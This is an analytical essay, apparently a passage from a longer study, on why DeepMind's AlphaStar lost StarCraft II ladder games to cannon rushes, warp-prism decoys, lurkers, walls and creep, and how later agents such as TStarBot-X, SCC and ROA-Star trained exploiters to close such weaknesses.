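The Protoss agent scouted more than the other agents, but apparently never against other Protoss players, who beat it twice with cannon rushes. The Terran agent searched for hidden barracks only against Terran players, and did not visit their bases. It searched in five games, the same five in which Liu describes a barracks rush. Something in those games may have prompted the search, or Liu may have noted searches only in games where they mattered.

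The Zerg agent scouted with overlords, slow flying units that Zerg players need anyway to support a larger army. This takes no workers away from mining, but an overlord can arrive too late to reveal an early attack. Overlords can still be useful near home. *The Art of Cannon Rushing*, a forum guide, warns attackers that a defender with an overlord watching the second base will probably send workers at once.

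Liu suggests that training may have discouraged scouting because sending a worker to scout reduces income. Skipping scouting could have been reasonable against league opponents. Suppose one opponent in a hundred rushes, and scouting prevents half the losses to rushes. Scouting then adds at most half a percentage point to the win rate, which may not make up for the lost income. On the ladder, avoiding half of the thirteen losses would have added about seven percentage points.

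AlphaStar sometimes scouted for particular buildings. A commenter on the forum LessWrong first wrote that it looked only at units, then corrected this after watching an interview with Vinyals and TLO, who showed it checking for an advanced Zerg building. They also said that it was worse at scouting than at other parts of the game and that this weakened its strategies.

Better scouting would probably not have prevented most of the losses. AlphaStar missed the attack in three of the thirteen games, saw signs but did nothing in one, and responded badly in five. Liu's notes on the other four are too brief to show which of these happened. Players can usually see cannons beside their base without a scout, but deciding how to respond is harder.

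### What other observers saw

Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent examined the same replays in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). They report that Grandmasters easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as cannon rushes. They say AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively and knew little about what its opponents were doing, which left it vulnerable to cannon rushes in games between two Protoss players. This supports Liu's reading, although they were presenting a rival program and had a reason to stress AlphaStar's faults.

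*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) shows a Master player attacking the Zerg version of AlphaStar with cannons, shield batteries and immortals. AlphaStar built spore crawlers, stationary defences that can hit only flying units. These might have helped against a warp prism but were useless against everything else in the attack. The paper does not identify the game, so it may be one of those Liu describes.

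A poster in *AlphaStar paper is out*, a thread on Blizzard's forum, describes a bunker rush by the professional Reynor. The agent did nothing about the bunker, and after Reynor removed it, the agent built a base at a more distant site. This is weaker evidence because the poster is hostile to the whole project and does not say which version was playing.

*AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, a 2019 LessWrong essay, argues that AlphaStar had no decent response to strategies that had not developed in its league. The claim is too strong in general, since AlphaStar beat some rushes and adapted well in Terran game 15. The essay's author also thought AlphaStar placed buildings badly. In five later exhibition games against Serral, four of which AlphaStar won, the author saw it leave gaps between buildings that let Zerg units in to kill workers.

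### Human players lose to these attacks too

Cannon rushes sometimes beat human players on the ladder too. The Zerg player who lost in under three minutes in 2025 was in Master league, and a Diamond player in another game on Spawning Tool lost in about two. Greg "IdrA" Fields, one of the strongest Zerg professionals outside Korea in his day, once lost to a cannon rush that blocked the way with only two pylons. PC Gamer's *Crush the rush in StarCraft II* calls early defence a weak point for Zerg, the race AlphaStar was playing in most of its losses to these attacks.

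So a single defeat like Protoss game 24 is not evidence of an unusual flaw. Four wins in 17 games looks worse, but a fair comparison requires knowing how often human players with AlphaStar's ratings survive the same attacks, and nobody appears to have published that figure.

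## Mid-game losses to decoys, hidden units and blocked entrances

Nine of AlphaStar Final's 29 ladder losses came neither from an early attack with buildings nor from an opponent who was better all round. In at least three of the nine, AlphaStar was ahead in the middle of the game. It then spent minutes at a time repeating the same bad response to a problem, such as a transport that kept coming back or a site where it could not build.

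A replay shows what an agent did but not why. Liu often writes that AlphaStar did not know something, but an agent can also learn a rule and fail to act on it. Comparing games sometimes shows which happened. If the same agent followed the rule in another game, it had learned the rule but failed to act on it. If it broke the rule whenever the rule applied, "did not know" is fair in the limited sense that its play never depended on the rule.

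The last column of this table shows the results of that test on Liu's notes. Zerg 24 and Terran 16 belong mainly with the other kinds of loss, but similar problems came up in both.

| AlphaStar's race and game | Opponent | What went wrong | What the replay supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerg 22 | Protoss, Grandmaster | Army followed a raiding transport | Did not act |
| Zerg 24 | Protoss, Master | Army followed a raiding transport | Did not act |
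| Zerg 26 | Terran, Master | Lost a base trade with the larger force | Unclear |
| Zerg 28 | Terran, Grandmaster | No answer to teleporting warships | Did not act |
| Protoss 28 | Zerg, Master | Did not replace a lost detector | Did not act, may not have known |
| Zerg 27 | Terran, unranked | Army circled outside a wall | Unclear |
| Terran 16 | Protoss, Grandmaster | Raiders circled outside a wall | Unclear |
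| Terran 20 | Zerg, Master | Kept trying to build on creep | Did not know |
| Zerg 3 | Protoss, Grandmaster | Never replaced a failed building | Did not act |

### Warp prisms as decoys

In Zerg game 22, a Grandmaster Protoss player started poorly. In the middle of the game he put a few strong units in a warp prism and kept AlphaStar's army busy with them for a long time, then won the last battle. A Master player did much the same in game 24 with one prism and two immortals, after a cannon at AlphaStar's second base had hurt its economy.

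Liu likens game 22 to MaNa's win over the camera prototype. In both games, the player was in a poor position and used a transport to gain time until he could win a battle. The player in game 24 chose the same units as MaNa but had less need to gain time, because AlphaStar's economy was already weak.

AlphaStar Final had trained for much longer than the camera prototype, so short training can't fully explain this weakness. The camera could still be part of the reason, since both versions had to use one.

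Liu's tables differ on which units the human used in game 22. One lists two archons, powerful floating units that damage everything around their target, and the other lists dark templar. No second account of the game has turned up, but the tables could both be right, because a Protoss player can merge two dark templar into an archon. Professionals combined the two that summer. Spawning Tool labels the Protoss player's plan in an August 2019 game, played on one of AlphaStar's four ladder maps, as both "Archon Drop" and "Dark Templar Rush".

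The difference matters because AlphaStar's army could shoot back at archons, but without a detector it couldn't attack dark templar, which are invisible. Bringing the army home to fight dark templar would have been useless as well as excessive.

In either case AlphaStar could see the prism when it reached the base. As in January, AlphaStar only needed to leave a few defenders at home, such as queens and spore crawlers, and attack with everything else. Queens are slow Zerg units that can shoot at flyers, and this agent often used them in its army. But the agent relied most on ravagers, which can hit a flyer only with a delayed artillery shot that a moving transport easily avoids. Ravagers could chase the prism away but would rarely kill it.

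A commenter on Korzekwa's analysis described a similar mismatch from January, when the prototype used three oracles to follow MaNa's warp prism, although oracles cannot shoot at air units. The commenter said the ladder agents made similar mistakes.

The Zerg agent had learned to split its army when attacking. In game 10, it divided its troops into three groups, sent zerglings around the side of a Protoss army on a narrow platform and destroyed that army with ravagers. It also split its army in game 23. However, it didn't do so when a small raid threatened its base.

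AlphaStar did react to raids. A poster in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a thread on the StarCraft site TL.net, wrote that the problem was the January agent's perfectly consistent reaction to MaNa's prism. This seems to be true of the ladder games too.

AlphaStar defended well against many ordinary raids. The Protoss agent repelled a Grandmaster's attack through a nydus worm, a Zerg tunnel that brings troops up inside the enemy base. The Terran agent defeated four hellions, fast flamethrower vehicles, that a transport had dropped in its base. In Zerg game 8, a Protoss player's drop achieved little, though Liu blames this on poor execution.

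Sending a large force home works against raiders that stay and fight until one side is dead. It fails against a warp prism that leaves before the force arrives. Training probably rewarded the large response because most raiders stayed to fight.

### Drops on several fronts and a base trade

In Zerg game 26, a Master Terran player kept AlphaStar occupied by dropping troops in several places, but AlphaStar still built up an advantage. The human then sent his army to attack AlphaStar's bases while AlphaStar's army was attacking his, and the game became a base trade.

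Liu's screenshot shows AlphaStar with 135 supply and the human with 38, supply being the game's measure of the size of a player's forces, including workers. But the human destroyed buildings faster and took care to keep some of his own standing and hidden from AlphaStar. Liu writes that AlphaStar's troops wandered around the map while its last buildings fell, and that it neither searched properly for the human's buildings nor built a new one in a hidden place.

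The drops appear to have stretched the agent's attention. Camera movements made up 49% of its commands in this game, the highest share in any of AlphaStar's ladder games. The Zerg agent's average was 37%. Some of those movements may have come from the search at the end. The human was slower than AlphaStar, with 144 EPM to its 197.

AlphaStar's best response was to refuse the trade. A player with the larger army can bring it home, destroy the attackers and then win without hurrying. If it was too late for that, AlphaStar could have sent a worker to build something in a far corner and used overlords to search for the human's buildings. A Zerg player needs roughly fifteen of these flying units to support 135 supply, so AlphaStar probably had plenty of scouts.

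Finding the buildings might not have been enough, because Terran players can lift many of their buildings into the air and most of the Zerg agent's usual troops cannot shoot at flyers. Liu does not say whether the human lifted his buildings. If he did, AlphaStar needed to start making anti-air units before the trade began.

Liu's conclusion that AlphaStar had not learned how a player wins the game seems too strong, since AlphaStar was attacking the human's buildings. If AlphaStar Final, like the January agents, could not resign, its league games ended when one side lost its last building, so this rule also decided the results it trained on.

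A close race between two players who are both nearly out of buildings must have been rare in training. Human replays would have helped little, because people usually resign long before that point. AlphaStar played this situation badly in this game, but it is hard to tell whether it failed to recognise the danger to its own buildings or recognised it too late.

Zerg game 17 is a partial counterexample. Another Master Terran player, who Liu thought played like a Grandmaster, often dropped troops in several places at once. The drops did real damage, but he failed to set up his siege tanks, which fire much farther once anchored, and AlphaStar broke through his defence and won. AlphaStar could survive this style of play, at least against an opponent who made a serious mistake in defence.

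### Teleporting battlecruisers

AlphaStar was close to winning Zerg game 28 when its opponent, a Grandmaster Terran player, brought out a battlecruiser, a large flying warship that can teleport anywhere on the map about once a minute. The human used it to appear over AlphaStar's bases, kill workers and overlords, and leave. AlphaStar's income fell, and losing overlords also limits how many new units a Zerg player can build.

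The human kept adding battlecruisers until AlphaStar's lead was gone, and eventually won with a group of them. Near the end, AlphaStar's overlords, which have no weapons, flew straight at the battlecruisers. Liu takes this as a sign that the agent could no longer play the position competently, though it may have been trying to scout.

AlphaStar could see the battlecruisers over its bases, and it could have countered them with corruptors, Zerg flyers that specialise in killing large ships. Queens and spore crawlers near the workers would have protected the economy while it prepared the corruptors. It could also have pressed its early advantage, since a single battlecruiser is so expensive that the rest of the human's army was probably small.

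Liu calls the battlecruiser attack a novel tactic, but battlecruisers are standard Terran units, and AlphaStar's human training games must have included some. In Zerg game 4, a Terran player raided the same agent with a battlecruiser and lost both the ship and the game, so the agent could deal with one battlecruiser. In game 28, it failed to change its army as the threat grew. *Revisiting of AlphaStar*, a later article that also analyses the replays, lists changes in tactics among the things the agent lacked.

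The Terran agent had a similar problem in game 13, where the Protoss player's tempests killed its forces one at a time. AlphaStar lost its second base and ran out of income. Terran has units that can chase tempests, but Liu saw no effective counterattack, and he partly blames the lack of scouting. In Terran game 3, the Protoss player's key late unit was one that casts psionic storms, which damage everything in an area. The player landed several good storms in the final battle.

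### Hidden units and detectors

Some StarCraft units, including observers and dark templar, are always invisible. Others can hide temporarily: banshees spend energy to stay invisible, and many Zerg units can burrow underground. An opponent cannot target any of these hidden units without a detector nearby. Protoss players detect them with observers and photon cannons, Terran players with missile turrets and ravens, and Zerg players with spore crawlers and overseers, which are upgraded overlords.

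Detection is especially important against the lurker, a Zerg unit that attacks only while burrowed. It shoots a line of spines along the ground, hitting every ground unit in the way. Troops without a detector can walk into lurkers and die without being able to fire back.

This happened to the Protoss agent in game 28, its only loss to a Master player. The human began with an attack through a nydus worm, which AlphaStar survived, and later defended with several lurkers. The human killed AlphaStar's observer, and the agent did not build another. Its army advanced, took damage from the lurkers, retreated and advanced again. Liu says this continued for several rounds over minutes, although AlphaStar had everything it needed to produce a detector.

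The human issued 6,231 commands, the most by anyone in the ladder games, and averaged 261 EPM to AlphaStar's 219. The lurkers may not have been the only reason he won, but they stopped an army that might otherwise have been strong enough to attack.

AlphaStar had enough information to notice the danger. Vinyals and colleagues list among the agent's inputs the health of its own units and a map layer that marks whether they are under attack. The interface hid most details of invisible enemies unless a detector was present. So the agent would have received data showing its troops losing health to enemies it could not target, which a human player would take as a clear sign to build a detector.

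An observer takes few resources and little time to build, and a new one escorted by the army would have worked. The agent could also have used one of its usual oracles, which can briefly reveal hidden units, or left the lurkers alone and attacked somewhere else.

Liu asks whether AlphaStar had ever learned that a player needs a detector to fight invisible units. It had built an observer earlier in the game, but this doesn't prove that it had learned what observers are for. Human Protoss players routinely build an observer before they meet any hidden units, and an agent could copy that habit without connecting it to attacks by hidden units. To tell the difference, someone would have to check whether AlphaStar built more observers in games where hidden units appeared, and Liu's notes are not detailed enough for this.

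The Zerg agent's record against hidden units was mixed. In game 11, which it was already losing after the barracks attack, Liu criticises it for having no defence against invisible banshees. In game 14, it beat a Terran player who raided with hellions and banshees. In game 6, a Master player's raids with dark templar and other units had little effect, and AlphaStar won. It very likely had detectors in that game, though it may have killed the raiders by some other means.

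### Units that circle outside a wall

Players often block the entrance to a base with buildings so that fast enemy units can't run in. Terran players usually use supply depots, which they can lower into the ground to let their own units through. A wall is only a temporary obstacle, because attackers can shoot it down.

In Zerg game 27, an unranked Terran player blocked the entrance with supply depots. AlphaStar had the advantage in the middle of the game but didn't attack. Its troops went back and forth around the buildings, and it later lost. It could have broken in, because it was building ravagers as usual, and their artillery can destroy buildings from a distance.

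Liu gives two explanations for AlphaStar's failure to attack: it did not know how to get past the depots, and it did not know where the enemy base was, because the road was blocked and it never sent an overlord to look. The second explanation can be only partly right, because on a two-player map each player knows where the other started. AlphaStar could not see the buildings and troops behind the wall, but an overlord could have flown over and revealed them.

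AlphaStar had the information to recognise an obstacle, since its inputs marked which areas units could cross and the depots should have been visible to troops standing beside them. But the replay doesn't show whether it had failed to learn that attacking the wall would open the way, or had learned this but rated an attack as too risky when it couldn't see what was inside.

In Terran game 16, a Protoss player walled off the entrance to his base, and AlphaStar's hellions kept driving around outside. Hellions are bad at destroying buildings, so they were poorly suited to breaking the wall. AlphaStar could have brought them home to defend and relied on its aircraft, which can fly over a wall. The wall probably did little to decide the game, which the Protoss player won through better all-round play.

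Walls worked against AlphaStar because its early raids depended on reaching the workers. In Terran game 12, four hellions killed all of a Protoss player's workers because he left his entrance open and was slow to move them away. In game 27 of the same series, hellions killed nine workers in another open base. Zerglings did similar damage in Zerg game 8. All three opponents were Master players, and they lost.

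Liu shows a related mistake in which workers, rather than buildings, blocked the way. A human had surrounded a photon cannon with workers, and AlphaStar kept ordering its dark templar to attack the cannon, even though they fight hand to hand and couldn't reach it. The templar could have killed the workers first, which would have cleared a path and also damaged the human's economy. The workers were in plain view, so the problem was AlphaStar's choice of target.

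### Creep and a building that never appeared

AlphaStar's clearest failure to follow a rule came in Terran game 20. A Master Zerg player took a mining site and covered the ground with creep, which Terran players cannot build on. From about ten minutes into the game, AlphaStar kept trying to build a base there.

AlphaStar tried to place a command center, the main Terran building, at 10 minutes 49 seconds and again at 14:30. It also tried to build a missile turret at 11:50 and 12:07. The game rejected every attempt. Meanwhile, the human attacked one of AlphaStar's other bases with ravagers and eventually won with mutalisks, which are fast flying raiders.

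Liu stresses that the game repeatedly returned a message that construction was impossible, but Vinyals and colleagues do not list such messages among AlphaStar's inputs. AlphaStar may therefore have had to notice for itself that no building had appeared. It could still see the creep throughout, because its inputs included one layer showing creep and another showing where players could build.

The simplest response was to build at another site, as the Terran agent did in games 11 and 14, when it established distant bases and gained an economic advantage. AlphaStar could also have destroyed the source of the creep, after which the creep slowly recedes. Zerg players often spread creep with hidden growths that an enemy needs a detector to attack. A missile turret is a detector, so building one beside the creep might have helped, but AlphaStar tried to build it on the creep.

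AlphaStar also tried several times to build on creep in Terran game 26, which makes it less likely that this was a single odd episode. Repeated attempts in both games are good evidence that the rule had little influence on where the agent chose to build. It may have avoided creep in most games only because it copied human players' usual base locations.

In Zerg game 3, AlphaStar tried to build a roach warren, which a Zerg player needs to produce roaches, sturdy ground troops that can develop into ravagers. A worker was standing on the site and construction failed. AlphaStar did not try again that game. This was one of only two games in which the Zerg agent did not move on to its usual ravagers.

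AlphaStar received a list of its own buildings, so it could observe that the roach warren was missing. It had also learned that the warren was useful, since it tried to prepare for its usual ravagers in this game too. It only had to move the worker or choose another spot, but it didn't follow up. The network may have treated the order to build as a completed step, because in human games such an order is normally followed by a finished building.

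Earlier in the same game, a human worker had blocked AlphaStar's second base by standing on the site, and AlphaStar sent its own worker to build at a third site instead. So the agent could recover from a blocked site, at least when placing a base. Liu does not say how the game ended, and AlphaStar won the other game it played without ravagers, so the missing building may not have caused the loss.

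### AlphaStar's own transports and hidden units

The Protoss agent was very good with warp prisms in its own attacks. It won all five games in which Liu praises its use of them. In Protoss game 17, it repeatedly picked up units just before enemy shots landed, then set them down again. Liu thought this looked scripted. In game 19, the human's early stalker attack went well until AlphaStar produced an immortal and a prism and used them together. In games 13 and 21, the agent combined a prism with disruptors.

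The Terran agent also used transports well in some games. In game 2, after fighting off the hellion drop, it dropped troops in the human's base and the human resigned. In game 7, its airlifted infantry wore down a Grandmaster Zerg player who could not keep up with the raids. But in game 26, Liu found that it controlled transports poorly and lost several groups of troops for nothing.

AlphaStar had also learned to exploit invisibility. In Terran game 27, it finished researching cloaking just as its banshee reached the enemy base, and the Protoss player resigned after seeing the banshee disappear. In Terran game 5, the human built no missile turrets and suffered the same kind of attack. Human Master players therefore also make the mistake of not having a detector, though they would be less likely to walk into the same hidden units for several minutes.

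The Zerg agent was a separate network, so it did not benefit directly from the Protoss agent's skill with warp prisms. It had presumably fought prisms in the league, but if the Protoss agent played there as it did on the ladder, it used them mainly to save units during a fight. The Zerg agent would then have had little practice against an opponent who kept a prism at the edge of its base and did not intend to fight until much later.

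## Later league-trained agents against human players

After 2019, other groups built StarCraft II agents with modified versions of AlphaStar's league. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists three: TStarBot-X and ROA-Star, both from Tencent, and StarCraft Commander (SCC), from the Beijing company inspir.ai. People won 34 of 145 reported games against them. Thirty of those wins came against ROA-Star, the only one of the three that professionals played at length.

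| | AlphaStar Final | TStarBot-X | SCC | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-ups | All | Zerg against Zerg | Terran against Terran | Protoss against Protoss |
| Maps | Four | Kairos Junction | Triton | Kairos Junction |
| Camera limit | Yes | No | No | None described |
| Average APM | 259 (Zerg agent) | 232 | About 400 | Under 240 |
| Peak APM | 1,192 (Zerg agent) | 609 | Under 1,000 | Under 800 |
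| Longest training | 44 days | 57 days | 58 days | 50 days |
| Wins and losses against people | 61–29 | 35–1 | 21–3 | 55–30 |

None of the three groups describes a cap like AlphaStar Final's 22 actions per five seconds. ROA-Star had to leave at least three game frames, about 130 milliseconds, between actions. Processing delays slowed SCC somewhat, but it had no separate limit.

### TStarBot-X

Han and colleagues could train at only about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed, and their plain copy of its league had produced little beyond two early attacks. To get more variety, they took the network that imitated human games and trained it further on six smaller sets of replays, each built around one unit or tactic, such as lurkers, nydus worms or an early rush with workers. Each of the six resulting networks became the starting point for a specialised exploiter.

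Exploiters also no longer always started training from scratch. A new exploiter could continue from an old one that still beat the main agent in 20% to 50% of games, so it started with a tactic that nearly worked.

Finally, TStarBot-X's developers wrote a few rules by hand and trained the main agent to follow them. One rule was to make an overseer, a detector unit, after seeing an enemy lurker. This rule addressed almost the same mistake that AlphaStar's Protoss agent had made against lurkers. In tests, TStarBot-X made more overseers against opponents with lurkers. But this method works only for mistakes the programmers already know about.

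Four ranked players together won one of 36 games against TStarBot-X. Two were Master players who normally play races other than Zerg, and they lost all 24 of their games. The other two were Grandmasters experienced with Zerg, and they lost 11 of 12. Each player played at least three games in a row, but the researchers do not report asking anyone to look for weaknesses. In about half the games, the agent followed a plan sampled from human replays, which made it harder to predict.

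The Grandmaster who won a game said TStarBot-X was "not good at multitasking and counter-multitasking". TLO had made a similar complaint about the early AlphaStar agents. TStarBot-X had no camera to move, so camera control can't explain its weakness. The criticism is one player's opinion after five games, though, and the group does not describe how he won.

### SCC

Wang and Peng (2019), in *SCC*, describe an early conference demonstration where SCC's developers let visitors play against agents of different strengths and styles, but do not report scores.

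Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *SCC*, report more formal tests, in which four players each played five games. SCC was still training between the tests, so each player faced a different version:

| Opponent | Rating | SCC's training | SCC's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 3,800 | 23 days | 5–0 |
| Master | 5,000 | 30 days | 4–1 |
| Grandmaster | 5,500 | 39 days | 3–2 |
| Grandmaster | 5,200 | 47 days | 5–0 |

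Wang and colleagues write that SCC won all its matches. It won every five-game set, but people won three of the 20 games. In some games, the developers asked the players to exploit the agent's weaknesses with "cheese", players' slang for risky surprise attacks. The developers say SCC reacted very well, but they don't say which tactics beat it in its three losses. The league had up to three main agents, and the developers picked one at random for each game, so a player could not count on meeting the same agent twice.

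On 21 June 2020, SCC's finished agents beat two professionals, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. Four straight wins are compatible with a true win rate as low as 40%. Against TIME, SCC massed Vikings, Terran aircraft that can land and fight on the ground. Human players rarely mass Vikings, but some later copied the tactic.

The professionals were more impressed by SCC's economy and constant raids than by its unit control, almost the reverse of what MaNa had said about the December 2018 agents. Huang and colleagues object that SCC acted far more quickly than people, while its developers call its speed comparable to that of top players. MaNa's average speed in December 2018 was about the same as SCC's, which supports the developers' comparison, although an agent probably wastes fewer actions.

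### Directing an exploiter at a weakness

AlphaStar's exploiters were rewarded only for winning, so they had to find good tactics by chance. When Wang and colleagues relied on the same process, their exploiters rarely discovered the reaper rush, an early Terran attack that people often use, and played it badly when they did.

The solution, called agent branching, was to copy the current main agent and give the copy an extra reward for following a chosen plan. The copy already played well, so it only had to learn the plan. The main agent could then practise against a strong reaper rush. The paper reports that the main agent learned to handle the rush very well, even against human players, but gives no win rates. Reapers had played a part in two of the three games that AlphaStar's Terran agent lost to other Terran players.

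Huang and colleagues automated the choice of plan for ROA-Star. They grouped human Protoss replays by how similar their build orders were and sampled 193 plans across the groups. While the main agent practised these plans, they kept running averages of how often it won with each one and how far its actual build order strayed from the plan.

These averages determined the targets for two new kinds of exploiter. One kind started as a copy of the main agent and took a plan from the 10% with the highest win rates. It kept that plan until its next reset, so it spent all its training improving one strong strategy. The other kind started from the network that imitated people and took a plan from the 15% that the main agent followed least accurately. This pushed it towards strategies that the league had neglected. After each reset, an exploiter had a 30% chance of becoming the first kind, a 50% chance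 of becoming the second and a 20% chance of becoming an ordinary AlphaStar exploiter.

Exploiters with neglected plans needed a different reward. AlphaStar's reward counts differences from the planned build order, so it can be high even when an agent leaves out the most important item. For example, if the plan is a gateway, a cybernetics core, a stargate, a stalker and a void ray, an agent that builds only the gateway, the core and the stalker is just two changes away from the plan. But it has skipped the void ray the plan was meant to produce and the stargate needed to build it.

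Huang and colleagues instead paid the exploiter for each correct item up to its first mistake. In this example, it would earn credit for the gateway and the core, then nothing more until it built the stargate. They also added a training penalty of

L = −log π(m)

where m is the missing item and π(m) is the probability that the network chooses to build it. The penalty is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.7 when it is 50%, so training pushes the network towards the missing item. It leaves decisions that have nothing to do with production alone.

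A test on six neglected plans measured how often an exploiter built the last item after getting everything before it right. With AlphaStar's reward, the figure was zero for all six plans after 400 million training steps. With the new method, it was between 50% and 80%.

The main agents also became harder to beat. In five-day training runs, a reimplementation of AlphaStar won 6% of games against the rival main agent it did worst against. Adding the new exploiters raised this to 21%. Giving exploiters random plans raised it to only 12%, so choosing the plans carefully helped.

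The complete ROA-Star system reached 50% because it also trained agents to scout. A separate network, trained on human games, predicted what the opponent had built out of sight. Every 30 seconds, the agent received a reward if new information had made the prediction more accurate. For example, if the network's probability for a hidden building that existed rose from 20% to 80%, its error fell from 1.61 to 0.22, and the agent received the difference, 1.39.

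Agents with this training found new enemy buildings much sooner. Their win rate rose from 22% to 52% against an opponent that always massed stalkers with blink, and from 50% to 56% against one that hid its dark templar building away from its base.

DeepMind claimed that AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse over time because the main agents had become more robust. Exploiters in Huang and colleagues' reimplementation also did worse over time, yet after ten days its main agent won just 1% of games against the hardest opponent from the two leagues, compared with 44% for ROA-Star's. A decline in the exploiters' results therefore doesn't prove that a main agent is robust. The reimplementation had much less computing power than DeepMind's league, so AlphaStar Final was probably less fragile than that 1% suggests.

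### Training exploiters with less data

Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, tried to make exploiters learn faster by letting them use the main agent's own estimate of its prospects. An ordinary exploiter has to wait until the end of a game to learn whether its actions helped. Theirs receives, at each step before the end,

r = R − αγ max Q

where R is the game's usual reward and max Q is the main agent's estimate of its prospects if it makes its best next move. The discount γ is slightly below 1, and α is a small weight.

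They tested it in *For Honor*, a sword-fighting video game, where a win was worth 10 points, a loss −10, and α was 0.01. If an exploiter's attack lowers the main agent's estimate from 5 to −5, the exploiter's reward at that step is about 0.1 higher. In each of three 24-hour runs, the league produced 11 exploiters that beat the current main agent in at least 85% of duels. The best run with any other kind of exploiter produced nine. The best resulting main agent won 80% of duels against one trained with ordinary exploiters.

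Bairamian and colleagues did not test the method in StarCraft II or against people, and it may help least with weaknesses like AlphaStar's. An agent that doesn't recognise a decoy as a threat may keep rating its position highly, which would discourage the exploiter from continuing. The researchers accept that the agent's estimates will be inaccurate, so they keep the game's real reward and give the estimate a small weight. In Connect 4, an exploiter that relied only on a flawed estimate lost most of its games.

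### Professionals who could play again

Huang and colleagues gave human players the best chance to find an agent's weaknesses. They invited three professionals, Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, who ranked 19th, 25th and 39th among the world's Protoss players. Each played 20 games against the same network, in two ten-game sessions a week apart. The players could watch replays between games, and the developers encouraged them to try different ways of beating it. Jieshi and MacSed chose to be paid by result, at 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss.

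ROA-Star won 32 of the 60 games. It drew 10–10 with each of Jieshi and MacSed and beat Cyan 12–8. Its win rate started high against all three and fell as they learned more about it. It would have won a best-of-five series against each player, so it must have won at least three of the first five games in each match. It therefore won at most seven of the last 15 games against Jieshi and at most seven of the last 15 against MacSed.

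Huang and colleagues conclude that the players never found a strategy that could beat the agent continuously. That seems right, because a player who had found one early would have won far more than ten games. But the final scores combine early and later games, and the later games are more relevant to how well the agent performs against players who have studied it. A longer series might have gone in the humans' favour. The results also don't support the group's description of ROA-Star as superhuman.

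The agent then played two best-of-three series against herO, the second-ranked Protoss player in the world. It won the first 2–0 and lost the second 2–1. Five games are too few to tell whether herO had adapted.

These games would be the best place to look for AlphaStar's old mistakes, but Huang and colleagues do not explain how the professionals won. The shortest game, whose winner they do not name, lasted three minutes, so an early attack probably decided it.

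*VGC-Bench* (2025) reports that its strongest agent for competitive Pokémon won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one. The feedback was that strong players could similarly adapt to the agent and beat it after enough games in a row. Exploiters trained against four of the project's agents reached win rates of almost 100%.

More recent StarCraft II work includes agents built on language models. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (August 2026) tested one, EpicStar, against the game's built-in opponents, including versions that rush. The main comparison used difficulty levels 5 and 6, which are below Elite. Built-in opponents don't study an agent and change their plans, so these tests are much easier than ROA-Star's.

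### Which results are comparable with AlphaStar's

TStarBot-X and ROA-Star were no faster on average than AlphaStar Final, and both played on one of its four maps, so speed and map don't seriously hinder a comparison with it. SCC was faster and played on a different map. The camera makes comparison harder, because AlphaStar Final had to choose where to look. Some of AlphaStar Final's mistakes might have persisted even with better exploiters in training.

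The choice of races limits the comparison most. All three successors played people only in mirror matches, where both sides use the same race. Only seven of AlphaStar Final's 29 losses were in such matches, and six of those were to cannons, hidden barracks or spine crawlers. The successors' records are therefore relevant mainly to early attacks with buildings. They are little evidence of how the new agents would handle teleporting battlecruisers or creep, which caused AlphaStar trouble in games between different races.

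The successors won a larger share of their mirror matches than AlphaStar did. AlphaStar's Terran agent won four of seven, while SCC won 21 of 24. AlphaStar's Zerg agent won five of six, while TStarBot-X won 35 of 36. But many of the successors' opponents were weaker than AlphaStar's or played an unfamiliar race. The successors also had to learn only one match-up, while each AlphaStar network had to learn three.

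The most direct evidence about AlphaStar's known weakness to cannon rushes is a video that Huang and colleagues published with their results. It shows AlphaStar losing to a cannon rush on the ladder, then ROA-Star scouting and stopping one by a professional. A single successful defence, chosen by the developers, can't show how often ROA-Star would survive, since AlphaStar's Protoss agent also stopped one of the three cannon rushes it faced.

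## What the losses show about strategic understanding

Liu concluded from the ladder replays that AlphaStar could neither reason nor plan, while DeepMind concluded from its training data that the agent had become steadily more robust. These claims conflict less than they seem, because "strategic understanding" covers several abilities, and an agent can have some without the others.

### Four abilities that leave traces in a replay

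A player who understands strategy should be able to infer a threat from indirect signs, drop a response that isn't working, switch plans when circumstances change, and apply the game's rules in unfamiliar positions. AlphaStar Final's ladder games provide evidence about all four abilities.

| Ability | Losses that count against AlphaStar | Games that count in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring hidden threats | Protoss 8: saw Zerg workers leaving home and carried on as normal | Terran 15: found hidden barracks and built a bunker at once |
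| Changing a failing response | Zerg 22 and 24: army kept chasing a transport. Protoss 28: army kept walking into lurkers | Zerg 23: built up other bases after cannons destroyed one |
| Choosing between plans | Zerg 26: stayed in a base trade despite having the larger army. Zerg 28: never countered battlecruisers | Terran 5, 15 and 17: opened differently against early attacks |
| Applying rules in unfamiliar positions | Terran 20 and 26: tried to build on creep. Protoss 24 and 29: mishandled cannons shielded by pylons | No clear case |

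AlphaStar's failures to change a response that wasn't working are the strongest evidence against strategic understanding. Scouting reduces income, so an agent that skips it may be taking a risk that usually succeeds. That reasoning can't justify sending an army into the same lurkers for minutes, because each retreat was further evidence that the attack was failing, and a detector required few resources.

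The losses provide less evidence about AlphaStar's ability to infer what an opponent is doing. In most of the games it lost to a surprise, it had seen no signs of what was coming. Protoss game 8 is the only clear test of this ability, and AlphaStar failed it. Its handling of unfamiliar positions is the hardest to judge because outsiders don't know which positions came up in its training league.

### Testing Liu's argument

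Liu says that a person who learns a few rules can deduce useful tricks from them, while AlphaStar learns only by induction from examples. It will lack any knowledge that is neither in human replays nor found by chance during reinforcement learning. He also says AlphaStar has only a plan A. When an air raid achieves little, AlphaStar tries another, and when it loses its second base, it builds a new one far away, where its workers are easy to kill.

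His main example of missing deduction, the lurker game, doesn't fit the argument well. Human players build detectors against lurkers all the time, so AlphaStar did not need to deduce the answer. It had almost certainly seen examples and failed to learn enough from them, which is a failure of induction.

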